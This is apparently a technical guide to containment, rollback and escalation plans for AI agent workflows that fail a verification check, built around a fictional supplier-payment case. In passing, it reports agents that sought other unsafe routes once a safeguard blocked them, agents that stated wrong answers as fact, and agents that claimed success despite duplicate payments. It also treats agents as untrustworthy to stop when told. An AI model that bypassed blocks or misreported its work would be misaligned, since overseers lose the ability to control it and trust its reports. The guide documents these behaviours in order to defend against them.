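# Containment and rollback plans for AI agent workflows that fail verification

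## What a failed check means in an AI agent workflow

An AI agent workflow is a multi-step job in which an AI model, usually a large language model, chooses or carries out actions through software tools. For example, it may use one tool to read an invoice and another to post a ledger entry or instruct a bank. At some point, a verifier checks the work and returns a verdict. The verifier may be an automated test, a fixed rule, a second model or a person.

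A failed check has more serious consequences in an agent workflow than with a chatbot. Someone who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot can ignore it, and nothing outside the conversation has changed. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) calls the chatbot's error an informational failure and the agent's an operational failure, because a deleted record or a committed payment persists whatever the agent does next. An outbound action is any action whose effect extends outside the workflow, including sending an email or writing to a shared database. Before the workflow runs, a containment and rollback plan sets out what the organisation will do about outbound actions when a check fails.

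### Where the checks sit

A failed check is easiest to handle when it comes before an action. The verifier inspects the action the agent proposes and either allows or blocks it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on such guards, distinguishes a clean failure, in which the action never takes effect and the agent can try again, from a silent failure, in which the action takes effect but has an unintended result. A guard turns some silent failures into clean ones, but only when the mistake is visible in the proposed action.

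A check after an action examines the action's actual effects, which may differ from what the software reported. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent approved to change the status of one invoice from pending to paid. Three things can go wrong even though every call looks normal. The company may block the supplier after the approval but before the action, leaving the approval out of date. An automatic database trigger may add a notification nobody approved. Or the reply to a payment request may get lost, and an agent that tries again may pay twice.

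The EffectMatch system compares the lasting changes an action made with the changes the application approved in advance. The result is an exact match or a divergence if the system has a complete account of the changes, and indeterminate if it doesn't. The workflow continues on its own only after an exact match. In tests on twelve business tasks, EffectMatch rejected the mismatch in all 39 combinations of task and fault, though the researchers chose those faults themselves. The method is strongest on a database that can hold a change back until the comparison ends. Once a payment has gone to an outside bank, the system can only flag the discrepancy and halt later steps. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) offers a lighter remedy for lost replies, in which software checks whether the intended result already exists before any retry.

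A check at the end of the run can catch problems that no single step shows, such as a batch of payments that exceeds the approved total, but it comes too late to prevent them. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies, and consider reviews of finished runs useful mainly for auditing and learning. They count 15 studies that work before execution, 8 that work during it and 6 that work afterwards. Checking the whole plan before execution requires a complete plan, which an agent does not have if it chooses each step based on the last result.

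### Why a late failure is harder to handle

*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into the information the model has gathered in its context, which software can always cut back to an earlier point, and the changes the agent has made in the outside world, only some of which are reversible. The later a check fails, the more of these outside changes there are likely to be. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists financial transactions, deletions and sent messages as irreversible. That grouping is coarse, since a bank may still cancel a payment that has not settled, but it is a fair warning that ordinary office work can include actions that are hard to undo. *Designing for Doubt* points out that an early irreversible action also limits which corrections are possible later.

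*Sherlock*, a system presented by Microsoft for running agent workflows, saves time by starting later steps while a verifier is still checking an earlier one. If the check fails, the system returns to the last verified output. Little is lost if the later steps only produced text or calculations, but if one of them had paid a supplier, returning to that output would not reverse the payment.

A check may also fail many steps after the error began. In an experiment reported in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), researchers deliberately broke the tools of four agents across 2,100 runs. Depending on the agent, 6% to 26% of runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact. Usually, the agent had accepted faulty data at first contact, without a retry or a warning, and built on it. Partial data did the most damage, while agents that were refused access outright tended to admit failure. The faults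 were planted in test tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a working payment system goes wrong. The mechanism is still a reason to examine the steps before the failed check. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* describes a tool that searches the record of a failed run for the first unrecoverable error.

### The terms of a response

A verification failure means the check ran and found the work wrong. On a dashboard, it can look the same as a verifier fault, in which the check could not run or finish and so gave no information about the work.

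The terms for responding to a failed check are easy to confuse, and people who confuse them tend to believe they have undone an action when they have only stopped it. Suppose an agent in an online shop updates prices and emails customers about them, and a check finds that one price is ten times too high.

| Response | What it does | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Stops further harm from the failed run before anyone knows the cause | The shop blocks all further price changes and emails from the run |
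| Repair | Gives the same work a bounded further attempt to pass the check | The agent recalculates the price once, and the same check judges it again |
| Rollback | Returns a system to an earlier recorded state | An engineer restores the price table saved before the run |
| Compensation | Offsets, through a new action, an earlier one that nobody can erase | The shop refunds customers who paid too much |
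| Fallback | Gets the work done, or safely stops it, when the workflow is unavailable | A clerk sets the day's prices by hand |

If repair fails or is not worth attempting, the organisation can reject the work by ending the run without accepting its output. Rejection alone does not undo what the agent has already done, and restoring the price table does not refund anyone.

Papers on agents differ on whether rollback includes compensation. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines rollback as a return to a checkpoint together with compensating actions for whatever has already taken effect. *Always-On Agents* (2026) applies the term to external effects such as payments, and found that few of the systems it surveyed could roll them back. A plan is safer if it uses "rollback" only for restoring a saved state, because using the same word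 for compensation hides the risk that compensation will fail. Restoring a table requires a saved copy and someone with access to it, while a refund requires money, the correct place to send it and often another party's cooperation. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that compensation can itself fail.

An agent workflow needs a fallback because blocking an unsafe action leaves the job unfinished and keeps the suppliers or customers who depend on it waiting. Dantas and colleagues' survey cites a study of agents handling transactions in which a safeguard stopped 94% of the unsafe actions. In most of the settings tested, however, the agents finished under 5% of their tasks correctly and without a safety violation, because they turned to other unsafe ways of doing the job. This is a single study, and the survey gives most of the field's main claims its lowest grade of certainty,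 but the need for a fallback doesn't depend on the exact figures.

The plan should also identify two owners. The next owner is the named person or staffed role that must act when a check fails. The accountable owner answers for the workflow and its results, whoever handles a given failure. In the shop, the next owner might be the pricing manager on duty and the accountable owner the head of sales. Whoever takes over needs a handover record, which describes the state of the interrupted run in writing. Before anyone relies on the plan, the organisation should hold an exercise in which someone deliberately causes a failure and the staff carry out the planned response and record what happened.

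### What the plan must name for every check

For each check in the workflow, a plan has to name the check, who takes over if it fails, and the containment step. In the shop, for example, a plan might say that if a new price is more than double the old one, the pricing manager on duty takes over, and price changes and customer emails from that run are suspended.

The name of the check has to be specific, because "validation error" could mean one bad price or a corrupted price list, and different people would need to handle each. The next owner has to be a person who is at work when the workflow runs, not a shared mailbox. Staff or software must be able to take the containment step without a diagnosis, since the diagnosis may take hours and the workflow may send its next email in seconds. If any of the three is missing, people will have to decide it during the failure, possibly while the agent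 is still running.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

The broadest official advice on AI agents is *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published on 1 May 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with two American agencies, NSA (the National Security Agency) and CISA (the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency), and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is meant for government, critical infrastructure and industry, and deals mainly with agents built on large language models. According to NSA's summary (2026), it groups the risks into five types: excessive privileges, insecure design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, the connections between components, and unclear accountability.

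Its closing advice is the most relevant to a failed check. Until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and plan for it, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A payment workflow, for example, could hold payments for an hour before release. The guidance also advises that agents should, by default, stop and escalate to a human reviewer in uncertain situations.

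That default is sound, but it only works if something detects the uncertainty. The agents in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* often accepted bad data as good, and an agent that does this has no uncertainty to escalate. The verifier therefore has to trigger the stop from outside the agent. The guidance allows for this, since it also recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when unexpected behaviour appears.

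The agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Paying suppliers does not fit that limit well, but the agencies evidently expect companies to try it anyway, because one of their scenarios involves a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems and email. In that scenario, an attacker uses the agent to approve payments without setting off an alert. A company that goes ahead with such a workflow is working outside the advice and has an even greater need for a containment and rollback plan. The guidance offers recommendations, but it includes no failure rates and no test of how well its controls work.

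NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026) is a later and narrower American text. It sets out ten voluntary practices, chiefly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it says they may also apply to organisations that deploy them. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls, such as unauthorised financial transactions. Many failed checks do not fit that description. For example, an agent can follow its instructions and still send money to the wrong account because the invoice carried the wrong number.

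### The supplier-payment case

In this fictional case, a company gives an agent 40 supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice, posts an entry in the company's ledger, submits a payment to the bank and sends the supplier a notice of payment. Payments lag behind the ledger entries. On invoice 24, a check finds that the bank account on the invoice differs from the one in the verified supplier record, the company's file of confirmed account details. The run then stands as follows.

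| Item | Number | State |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger entries | 23 | Posted |
| Payments, settled | 4 | The money has reached the recipients' accounts |
| Payments, pending | 7 | Submitted, and the company can still cancel them |
| Payment notices | 11 | Sent to suppliers |
| Invoice 24 | 1 | Failed the bank-account check |
| Remaining invoices | 16 | Not yet processed |

Two of the 11 payments went to the same supplier as invoice 24. One of them has settled and the other is pending.

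This is a verification failure because the check ran and found a mismatch. It ran before any money was paid on invoice 24, but too late to stop the two earlier payments. The mismatch alone does not establish the cause. The supplier may have changed banks without anyone updating the record, someone may have mistyped a digit, or the invoice may be a forgery.

The company now has to decide quickly what to record about the failure and whether the agent should retry invoice 24. It needs to know whether pausing the agent also stops the seven pending payments or the bank will make them anyway, and it has to decide whether to hold all seven or only the one to this supplier. It also needs to establish who can cancel a payment and what that person must know about the 23 invoices already in the ledger. It has to find out which account received the settled payment and whether it can get the money back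 if that account was the wrong one. It must decide what to tell a supplier who has a notice of a payment that may never arrive. It also needs to know whether the accounts staff can process the other 16 invoices by hand before they fall due, and whether anyone has ever tried. Finally, it has to decide what conditions must be met before the agent handles another invoice.

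## Recording the failed check and choosing repair, rejection or escalation

When the check on invoice 24 fails, an automatic hold stops the run's further outbound actions. The company must then decide whether to let the agent retry the invoice, to reject it, or to have a person take over. Whoever decides will not have watched the run, so the decision depends on what the software recorded when the check failed.

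### The failure record

A useful failure record includes the name and version of the check, the expected and observed values, the evidence, the step, the actions already taken, the containment step triggered and the next owner. It should also include the type of failure and the number of repair attempts used, because the choice of response depends on both. The record for invoice 24 could look like this.

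| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Invoice 24 of 40, after reading the invoice and before posting the ledger entry |
| Check | Supplier bank account match, version 3 |
| Type of failure | Verification failure: the check finished and found a mismatch |
| Expected value | Account ending 4417 (verified supplier record) |
| Observed value | Account ending 9082 (invoice) |
| Evidence | Copy of the invoice file, and of the supplier record as it stood when the check ran |
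| Actions already taken | 23 ledger entries posted; 4 payments settled and 7 pending; 11 payment notices sent |
| Related actions | 2 of the 11 payments went to this supplier, 1 settled and 1 pending; receiving accounts not yet confirmed |
| Repair attempts | None used; one fresh reading of the invoice allowed |
| Containment step | Hold on new ledger entries, payments and notices from this run |
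| Next owner | Accounts payable manager on duty |

Companies change their rules, so without the version, nobody can tell later whether failures rose because the invoices got worse or because someone tightened the check. The two account numbers let the manager see immediately whether one digit is wrong or the whole account is different. The entry "not yet confirmed" is there because an empty field could suggest there is nothing to look into.

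The table gives only the last four digits of each account, since a failure record may reach many people. Oracle A-Team, which publishes practical advice on Oracle's business software, recommends leaving sensitive data out of failure notifications. It also suggests including what the workflow has already tried and what the recipient should do next. This vendor advice comes without test results, but it takes little effort to follow.

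The evidence and the list of actions should come from the system where each action took effect, because a tool can report success without having done what the agent wanted. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that successfully saves a design file but leaves the dimension it was supposed to change at 1.5 mm. In the supplier case, the status of each payment should come from the bank's records.

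*From Proposal to Verified Effect* (Creadore, 2026) describes a system that labels an action as proposed, admitted or dispatched, and after dispatch as verified, failed or uncertain. A request that times out after dispatch stays uncertain until a person or program checks the outside system. These labels are useful in a failure record, even though adding a reliability layer for planning, checking and recovery did not increase completed tasks in Creadore's small trial. Agents passed 17 of 36 attempts both with and without the layer.

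### When the check itself breaks

If the supplier database had been offline when the agent reached invoice 24, the result would have been a verifier fault, not a verification failure. A check that crashes or times out is also a verifier fault. A check can also finish without reaching a verdict, for example because the supplier record contains no account number. When it comes to choosing a response, an inconclusive check counts as a verifier fault, because it gives no reason to believe the work is right or wrong.

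If the company treats a verifier fault as failed work, the agent may change an invoice that was correct. If it treats the fault as a pass, an unchecked payment goes out. The safe response is to keep the work on hold, fix the check and run it again.

Prompt Runner's *Verification And Repair* documents a small working version of this rule. Prompt Runner gives written tasks to AI agents and then checks the files they produce. Many of its checks are commands that end with an exit code, a number that shows how the program finished. Prompt Runner treats 0 as a pass, and 1 and most other codes as a verification failure. Task authors can reserve particular codes for infrastructure trouble, which Prompt Runner classes as verifier faults. A missing program normally counts as a verifier fault too, but a check that exceeds its time limit is labeled separately as a verifier timeout.

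After a fault, Prompt Runner halts and reports which command could not run and in which directory. It does not mark the task as failed or use up a repair attempt, because no repair can pass a check that cannot run.

The documentation describes an incident in which someone had moved the checking scripts down one directory, but the task still pointed to the old location. Every check ended with exit code 127, which conventionally means "command not found". Prompt Runner treated this as a failure of the work and discarded a finished job.

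The current rule has an exception that could let this happen again. If a missing program has a relative path (one that starts from the working folder), Prompt Runner counts its absence as a verification failure, because the agent may have been supposed to create it. The exception appears to cover the script in the incident, `bin/check_doc.sh`, which had a relative path. A company can avoid the problem by keeping its checks in a fixed place that the agent cannot change. Before each run, it can also test every check on one example that should pass and one that should fail.

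Prompt Runner then combines the check's verdict with the agent's own report. If the check passes, the task is normally complete, even if the AI service reported an error. If the agent reports success but the check fails, Prompt Runner starts a repair unless the run has reached its fixed limit on repair attempts. In that case, the run fails and Prompt Runner lists the requirements the work still does not meet.

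This scheme suits work on files, where a second attempt can overwrite the first. It doesn't account for payments or emails that have already gone out, so a payment workflow needs more detailed rules.

### False alarms and repeated attempts

Even a check that works as designed makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs are faulty, and a check catches 90% of faulty runs but also wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It flags 18 of the 20 faulty runs and 49 of the 980 sound runs, so only 27% of its 67 alarms are real, and two faulty runs pass unnoticed. False alarms outnumber real ones because sound runs are so much more common.

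An alarm from such a check is enough reason to hold the work but not to reject it. Holding it means someone has to be available to look at all 67 runs.

The assumed 90% may be too high. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested an older and fairly cheap model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a judge of agents' work on 161 prompts. It caught 54.8% of failures and wrongly flagged 5.2% of sound work. At those rates, the same 1,000 runs would produce about 11 correct alarms and 51 false ones, and 9 faulty runs would pass. A stronger model might do better, but a company should measure its own judge before relying on it.

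Fixed rules did much better in Dubey's tests. One rule recalculated the agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every required call. Together they caught 96% of failures in the first set of runs and 93% in the second, with no false alarms in 127 sound runs. The absence of false alarms in that sample is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 2%. The tasks also suited fixed rules because the answers could be recalculated. A fixed rule is the better first choice when it can perform the check needed.

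The bank-account check on invoice 24 is a fixed rule of this kind, so the company can trust that the two numbers differ.

Each repair attempt is another chance for a bad output to pass the check. If a check catches 90% of bad outputs and an agent makes five bad attempts, the chance that the check catches all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%. The chance that at least one passes is 41%.

This calculation assumes that the check has a 10% chance of missing an error on each attempt, independent of the other attempts. That may not hold in practice. A fixed rule that catches a wrong account number once will catch it all five times if the agent keeps submitting it. But if the agent changes its work in response to the check's messages, it may find a version that passes without being correct, and the risk could be higher than 41%.

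A second check may not solve the problem either. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* lists as a typical failure an agent that treats two reports as independent when both rest on the same faulty model of a part. Likewise, two checks that use the same misread invoice may make the same mistake.

The company should therefore set a low repair limit before the run. Once the check has caught the first bad attempt, the chance that it will wrongly pass a later one depends on the number of further attempts.

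| Further bad attempts | Check that catches 90% | Judge that catches 54.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 45% |
| 2 | 19% | 70% |
| 4 | 34% | 91% |

For work that leads to a payment, one repair attempt is a sensible default. If the verifier is a model whose verdict can vary, running it again on unchanged work should count as another attempt, because otherwise staff or software could repeat the check until it passes. Repeating a check is harmless only after a verifier fault, when the check produced no verdict. A pass after several failures deserves less trust than a pass at the first attempt, which is another reason to record the number of attempts.

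### Where to put the checks

Adding more checks catches more faults but also raises more false alarms and costs more. *Sherlock* found that a single verifier built from extra model calls could take up to 28.9 times as long as the original work and cost up to 53.2 times as much. More expensive verifiers were not always more accurate, and some made the results worse.

To find out where checks are most useful, the researchers introduced faults into individual steps of more than 100 workflows. They changed a step's instructions, removed information from earlier steps or replaced its output with a faulty one, and then measured how much worse the final answer became. Across more than 15,000 runs, faults in the last step did the most damage, because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step were the next most damaging, since a misunderstanding there could affect everything that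 followed. Among the middle steps, those that combined several inputs were the most vulnerable.

*Sherlock* checks the last step first, then the first step, and then the middle steps with the most inputs until the budget runs out. This order, combined with a method for choosing a verifier for each step, raised accuracy by an average of 18.3% over workflows without checks. The tests used small models from 2024 on reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, so the gain may differ on newer systems.

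Sherlock's ranking also reflects damage to the final answer, which is the wrong measure for a payment workflow, because a payment to the wrong account does harm during the run even if the final report is accurate. The first checks should therefore go right before outbound actions. Sherlock's order is a reasonable guide for the remaining budget. It supports checking the first reading of each invoice, because an error there passes into the ledger, the payment and the notice. Oracle A-Team similarly advises checking directly after any step that introduces uncertainty and again before the workflow changes data.

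When a verifier corrects an output, *Sherlock* may also keep the later steps if the new text is similar enough to the old. *Sherlock* found that text similarity measures worked fairly well for some tasks but no better than chance for code and mathematics, where it always repeats the later steps. Relying on similarity would be risky with payments, because two instructions that differ by one digit in the account number are almost identical as text. A payment workflow should compare such fields exactly.

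### What helps a repair succeed

Prompt Runner gives a repairing agent the requirements its work failed to meet and the output of each failed check. Research findings are mixed on whether more information improves repairs.

In Dubey's experiment, software returned each flagged run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. This recovered 45% of failures, compared with 16% when the agent simply tried again. Overall task success rose from 52% to 73%, with about one extra model call per run. Unexpectedly, the most effective message to the agent contained only the name of the failed check, with no values.

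An agent that knows the expected value might copy it without correcting the underlying mistake. On invoice 24, for example, an agent that learned the check expected an account ending in 4417 could enter that number and pass, and nobody would know why the invoice asked for a different account. The manager needs both account numbers, but the agent needs only the name of the failed check.

*Trace-Level Failure Boundaries for Engineering Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, reached a similar conclusion. It tested different repair messages on saved failures from agents that produce engineering models. More text from the verifier did not automatically help, but isolating information in the agent's memory that might be out of date helped to a limited extent. For invoice 24, this would mean discarding the agent's first reading and opening the invoice file again.

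A repair message won't help if the fault lies outside the agent's work. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) examined failure reports and found that 61% of failures in the largest category had causes outside the agent, such as expired credentials or an unavailable service. The other 39% came from the agent itself, for example when it chose the wrong tool. Both kinds could appear as the same failed tool call. Only a few reports showed a fix. Ten of those involved outside problems, and engineers solved all ten without changing the agent.

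The PROBE system in *Debugging the Debuggers* gives an agent repair guidance only if evidence supports the diagnosis and the agent can act on it. Even so, its leading diagnosis was correct in only 65% of 257 cases that agents had initially failed to solve. At that error rate, a workflow should escalate a failed repair to a person rather than run another automatic diagnosis.

### When an error hides a completed action

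A retry sends the same request again, whereas a repair changes the work. Both can repeat an outbound action that has already taken effect. If a payment request times out, the bank may never have received it, may still be processing it, or may have made the payment and lost the reply. The agent receives the same error in all three cases.

One protection against paying twice is to check the bank's records for the payment before sending another request. The other is an idempotency key, an identifier that the software sends with each request. If the bank receives the same key again, it returns the result of the first request instead of making another payment.

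*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* tested a tool wrapper, a layer of software around an agent's tools, that uses both a check and a key. The check can return yes, no or unknown, and the wrapper retries the call only if the check returns no, using the same key.

The researchers ran 300 simulated tasks, half with the wrapper and half without, at three levels of tool failure. Each task was either to record an invoice or to activate a customer account and send one welcome message.

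| Level of tool failure | Invoice runs with duplicates, without and with the wrapper | Customer runs with duplicates, without and with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 32%, 0% | 20%, 0% |
| Medium | 52%, 16% | 44%, 16% |
| High | 76%, 20% | 72%, 20% |

The direction of the effect is clear, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports a statistically significant reduction in every setting, but two of its six results narrowly miss the usual threshold. The comparison also favours the wrapper, because the researchers told the other agent to retry without checking and to leave out the keys.

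In a separate test, the researchers compared checking before a retry with checking and never retrying. The version without retries completed about 80% of tasks and produced duplicates in about 20%. The version with retries completed 72% and produced duplicates in 28%. The researchers considered the two versions comparable, but the result suggests that most of the benefit came from the check rather than the retry.

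However, checking has a limit when the first request is still in progress. Li (2026) studied this problem in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, using nine models and 25,930 runs on six simulated services, including billing, email and a database. Li introduced faults into particular requests and counted the actions that took effect. The six most capable models were told to do everything exactly once, but their results varied greatly with the type of fault.

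| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply got lost | Timeout | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but returned an error | Server error | 8% |
| The service carried it out 90 seconds after the agent sent it | Timeout | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

In the first case, the models usually checked the service, found the completed action and did not repeat it. In the third, they checked too early, found nothing and sent a second request. Even the best model, GPT-6 Astra, produced duplicates in 25% of these runs. In the last case, no error prompted a check, so only a key sent with the original request could prevent the duplicate.

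Li proves that checking alone cannot solve the problem of delayed requests. Suppose a company's rule guarantees payment even if the first request is lost. The company must then send a second request at some point, say within ten minutes. If the first request is not lost but takes twenty minutes, every check in the first ten gives the same result as if it were lost, so the company still sends the second request. Both requests then go through, and the supplier is paid twice.

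Waiting solves this only if the company knows the longest possible delay. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, waiting two minutes before checking gave the correct result in 99% of Li's runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, assuming a maximum delay of one hour gave the correct result in only 84% of runs, and the average run took almost 50 minutes. With idempotency keys attached automatically by software, 94% of runs were correct and the average run took 1.5 minutes.

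Keys prevent duplicate actions only if the retry reuses the original key. Li found no duplicates among 432 retries that reused the delayed request's original key. In another 56 cases, the first request had no key, and 68% of the retries produced a duplicate. Two agents created a new key for the retry, and both duplicated the action.

An agent may also choose the wrong key. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna a valid key for a retry and, in some versions of the test, an invalid second key. With only the valid key, the model used it in all 40 tests. It still used the valid key in 39 of 40 tests when the second key was called an "alternative key string", but in only 10 when the second key was called a "candidate recovery key".

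Two related models used the valid key every time, and the tests covered only four software tasks with the models' reasoning turned off. The result is still a good reason to have ordinary software store the key and attach it to every retry instead of leaving that choice to the agent.

Liu and colleagues also say that a retry is justified only if the service guarantees that the original key will prevent a second effect, or if there is reliable proof that the first request ended without effect and cannot still go through. A search that finds no payment is not enough, since the payment may appear later. Before using an agent, a company should therefore ask its bank whether it accepts such keys, how long it remembers them and how long a request can remain in progress.

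A key prevents a duplicate payment only if the agent repeats the request unchanged. The billing service in Li's simulation rejects a reused key if the payment details have changed. If an agent corrects the account number after a timeout and sends the payment under a new key, the bank will treat it as a new payment. The company must find out what happened to the first request before it allows this repair.

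The agent's own report cannot replace this inquiry. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, Li's agents reported that they had completed the task. When a service offered no way to look up earlier actions, the agents usually asked a human operator for help, and the duplicate rate was 13%, compared with about 30% for similar requests that they could look up. However, the simulated operator always knew what had happened, while a real accounts manager would have to find out from the bank.

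### Choosing the response

The choice between repair, rejection and escalation can follow fixed rules. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of recovering from unclear tool results in 37 simulated cases. A program that planned several steps ahead and two simple sets of rules each safely completed 28 cases. The planner took about 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, while each set of rules took about 0.14 seconds.

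The researchers then tested two small language models. In some runs, the models received only the evidence about what had happened, and in others they also received the planner's recommendation for the next action. With the recommendation, the models safely completed 30 of 58 cases, compared with 9 of 58 without it. A separate layer of software blocked unsafe actions in both groups, and it rejected 317 of the models' 399 proposals in the runs without the recommendation.

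The experiment was a simulation in which the planner knew every way the services could behave. No company has such complete knowledge of an outside service such as its bank's. The experiment also didn't test whether advice from simple rules would have helped the models as much as the planner's advice did. But the results support deciding on the response in advance and enforcing it outside the agent. The following table could serve as a starting point.

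| Type of failure | Side effects so far | Attempts left | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier fault or inconclusive check | Any | Any | Hold the work, fix the check and run it again; escalate if there is still no verdict |
| Tool failed, and the request certainly had no effect | None from this request | Yes | Retry after a pause |
| Tool failed, and the request certainly had no effect | None from this request | No | Escalate and use the fallback |
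| Tool result unclear | Possibly one | Yes | Check the outside system; retry only with the original key or proof that the first request ended without effect; otherwise escalate |
| Tool result unclear | Possibly one | No | Escalate |
| Verification failure that the agent can correct | None from this item | Yes | Repair, then run the same check |
| Verification failure | None from this item | No | Reject the work and use the fallback |
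| Verification failure | Earlier actions may share the fault | Any | Escalate immediately; allow only repairs that change nothing outside the workflow |

Escalation means passing the decision to the next owner while the work stays on hold. Rejection is suitable when the work has no further use and nothing else depends on the cause of the failure. For example, if an agent's draft ledger entry fails its check twice, the company can discard the draft and have a clerk write the entry. A retry limit should cover the whole task, because an agent whose limit resets after every error could retry indefinitely.

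Invoice 24 falls under the last row because the run has already made two payments to the same supplier. If the invoice is a forgery, those payments may also have gone to the wrong account, and the pending one could settle while the agent is working on a repair. Rejecting invoice 24 would leave both payments unexamined and might leave a genuine bill unpaid.

The software therefore sends the failure record to the accounts payable manager immediately. Meanwhile, the agent reads the invoice file again, which changes nothing outside the workflow and could reveal a misread digit. It finds the same account number, so it gets no further attempts and the invoice remains on hold for the manager. Even if the second reading had matched the supplier record, the manager would have had to decide which reading was right.

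## Stopping outbound actions

The automatic hold on invoice 24 stops new actions but does not affect the seven payments the bank already has. The company still has to decide what the stop should cover, then carry it out in an order that leaves nothing running unnoticed.

### How far a stop can reach

A stop can cover a single action or every agent in the company. Each scope leaves something running.

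| Scope | What stops | What keeps running | Cost in the supplier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | A single payment or message | The rest of the run, including later actions with the same fault | One late payment |
| One run | Everything new from this batch | Other runs of the workflow, and requests already sent | 17 invoices wait |
| One tool | Every use of that tool, such as the payment tool, in any run | Other tools, such as the one that sends notices | All payments by agents wait |
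| One credential | Everything that logs in with it | Agents with other credentials, and sometimes sessions that are already open | Any staff software that shares the login stops too |
| One agent | All of that agent's runs and tools | Other agents, including any that received jobs from it | Staff take over all of its work |
| All agents | Every agent workflow in the company | Requests already sent, and ordinary software acting on them | Unrelated work, such as customer support, stops |

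The order from narrow to wide is only approximate, because revoking a credential can affect a single run or, if ten programs share it, all of them.

Stopping one tool can cause a new problem if other tools depend on it. If the company blocks the payment tool but leaves the notice tool running, suppliers will receive notices of payments that nobody has made. A plan should therefore list which actions have to stop together.

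When nobody knows how far a fault extends, the safest rule is to hold every action that could share it and release each one once evidence shows it is unaffected. Actions could share a fault if they depend on the same supplier, source document, tool or credential. For invoice 24, that means holding the whole run and any payment to the same supplier from another run, since a forged invoice could have reached both.

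Without a limit, the rule would stop every agent after any failure. A wider hold is worthwhile if *p* × *L* exceeds *C*, where *p* is the chance that the fault affects the additional actions, *L* is the loss if it does and nobody stops them, and *C* is the cost of holding them until someone knows more. Suppose the six pending payments to other suppliers total £60,000, there is a 5% chance that the fault affects all of them, and a two-hour hold costs £100. The expected loss without a hold is £3,000, so the company should hold the payments. If stopping the customer-support agent as well would cost £5,000, and there is a 0.1% chance of a £60,000 loss through that agent, the expected loss is £60 and the agent should keep working.

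These figures are guesses, as they would be in a real failure. The company should do the calculation when it writes the plan, because nobody will have time for it while payments are going out. It should also distinguish between a hold, which staff can lift in seconds, and a cancellation, after which someone has to resubmit the payment. It should rely more on holds when it has less information.

### The order of a stop

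*Is your business prepared to shut down an AI agent*, an article by the vendor Acora, describes a shutdown as a coordinated process across several components rather than a single button. The following order works for most business workflows.

1. **Hold new actions at a gateway outside the agent.** A gateway is software that every outbound request has to pass through. It should tell the agent clearly that the request is on hold, because an agent that receives only a timeout may try again.
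2. **Pause queues and schedules.** A queue may contain actions that the agent approved before the failure, and a schedule may start the next run.
3. **Revoke the run's credentials.** This closes any route to the bank or the mail server that bypasses the gateway.
4. **Cancel or suspend pending requests.** These are already with an outside service, so staff have to contact that service. They need a login of their own, because the agent's login no longer works.
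5. **Save the state and the logs.** The saved state should include the agent's context, the contents of the queues, and the identifier of every request that has no confirmed result.
6. **End the process.** Staff also have to switch off any program that restarts the agent automatically, and look for other copies of it.
7. **Confirm from outside that nothing is still leaving.** The evidence should come from the bank's payment list, the mail server's log and the record of network traffic.

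Because an action can take effect late, as in Li's experiments, staff should finish the last step by checking the bank's list again after the longest delay the bank says is possible.

The gateway has to be outside the agent because the company cannot count on the agent to stop when told to. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, advises operators to assume that a model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. The survey therefore counts the software that executes and restricts an agent's tool calls among the components that the whole system's security depends on. A gateway is useless if the agent can bypass it, and the agents in the transaction study mentioned earlier did try alternatives once a safeguard blocked them.

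A gateway is most effective when it also keeps the credentials. It can add the bank login to each approved request without showing it to the agent. Closing the gateway then cuts the agent off from the bank immediately, and the agent has no copy of the login to use elsewhere. If the agent does hold credentials, revoking them is essential. In Dehghantanha's classification, an attack through a cloud service persists by means of the access token, and a token can remain valid after the process that used it has ended.

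### What goes wrong if the process ends first

Killing the agent's process as soon as an alarm goes off stops it from making new decisions, but can leave the company with less information and some of the agent's actions still under way.

In the supplier case, 12 of the 23 ledger entries have no payment yet. If those payments are waiting in a queue outside the agent, the queue will keep sending them after the agent is killed. If the list of pending payments exists only in the agent's memory, killing the process erases it, and staff have to use the ledger and the bank's records to work out which suppliers the agent has not paid.

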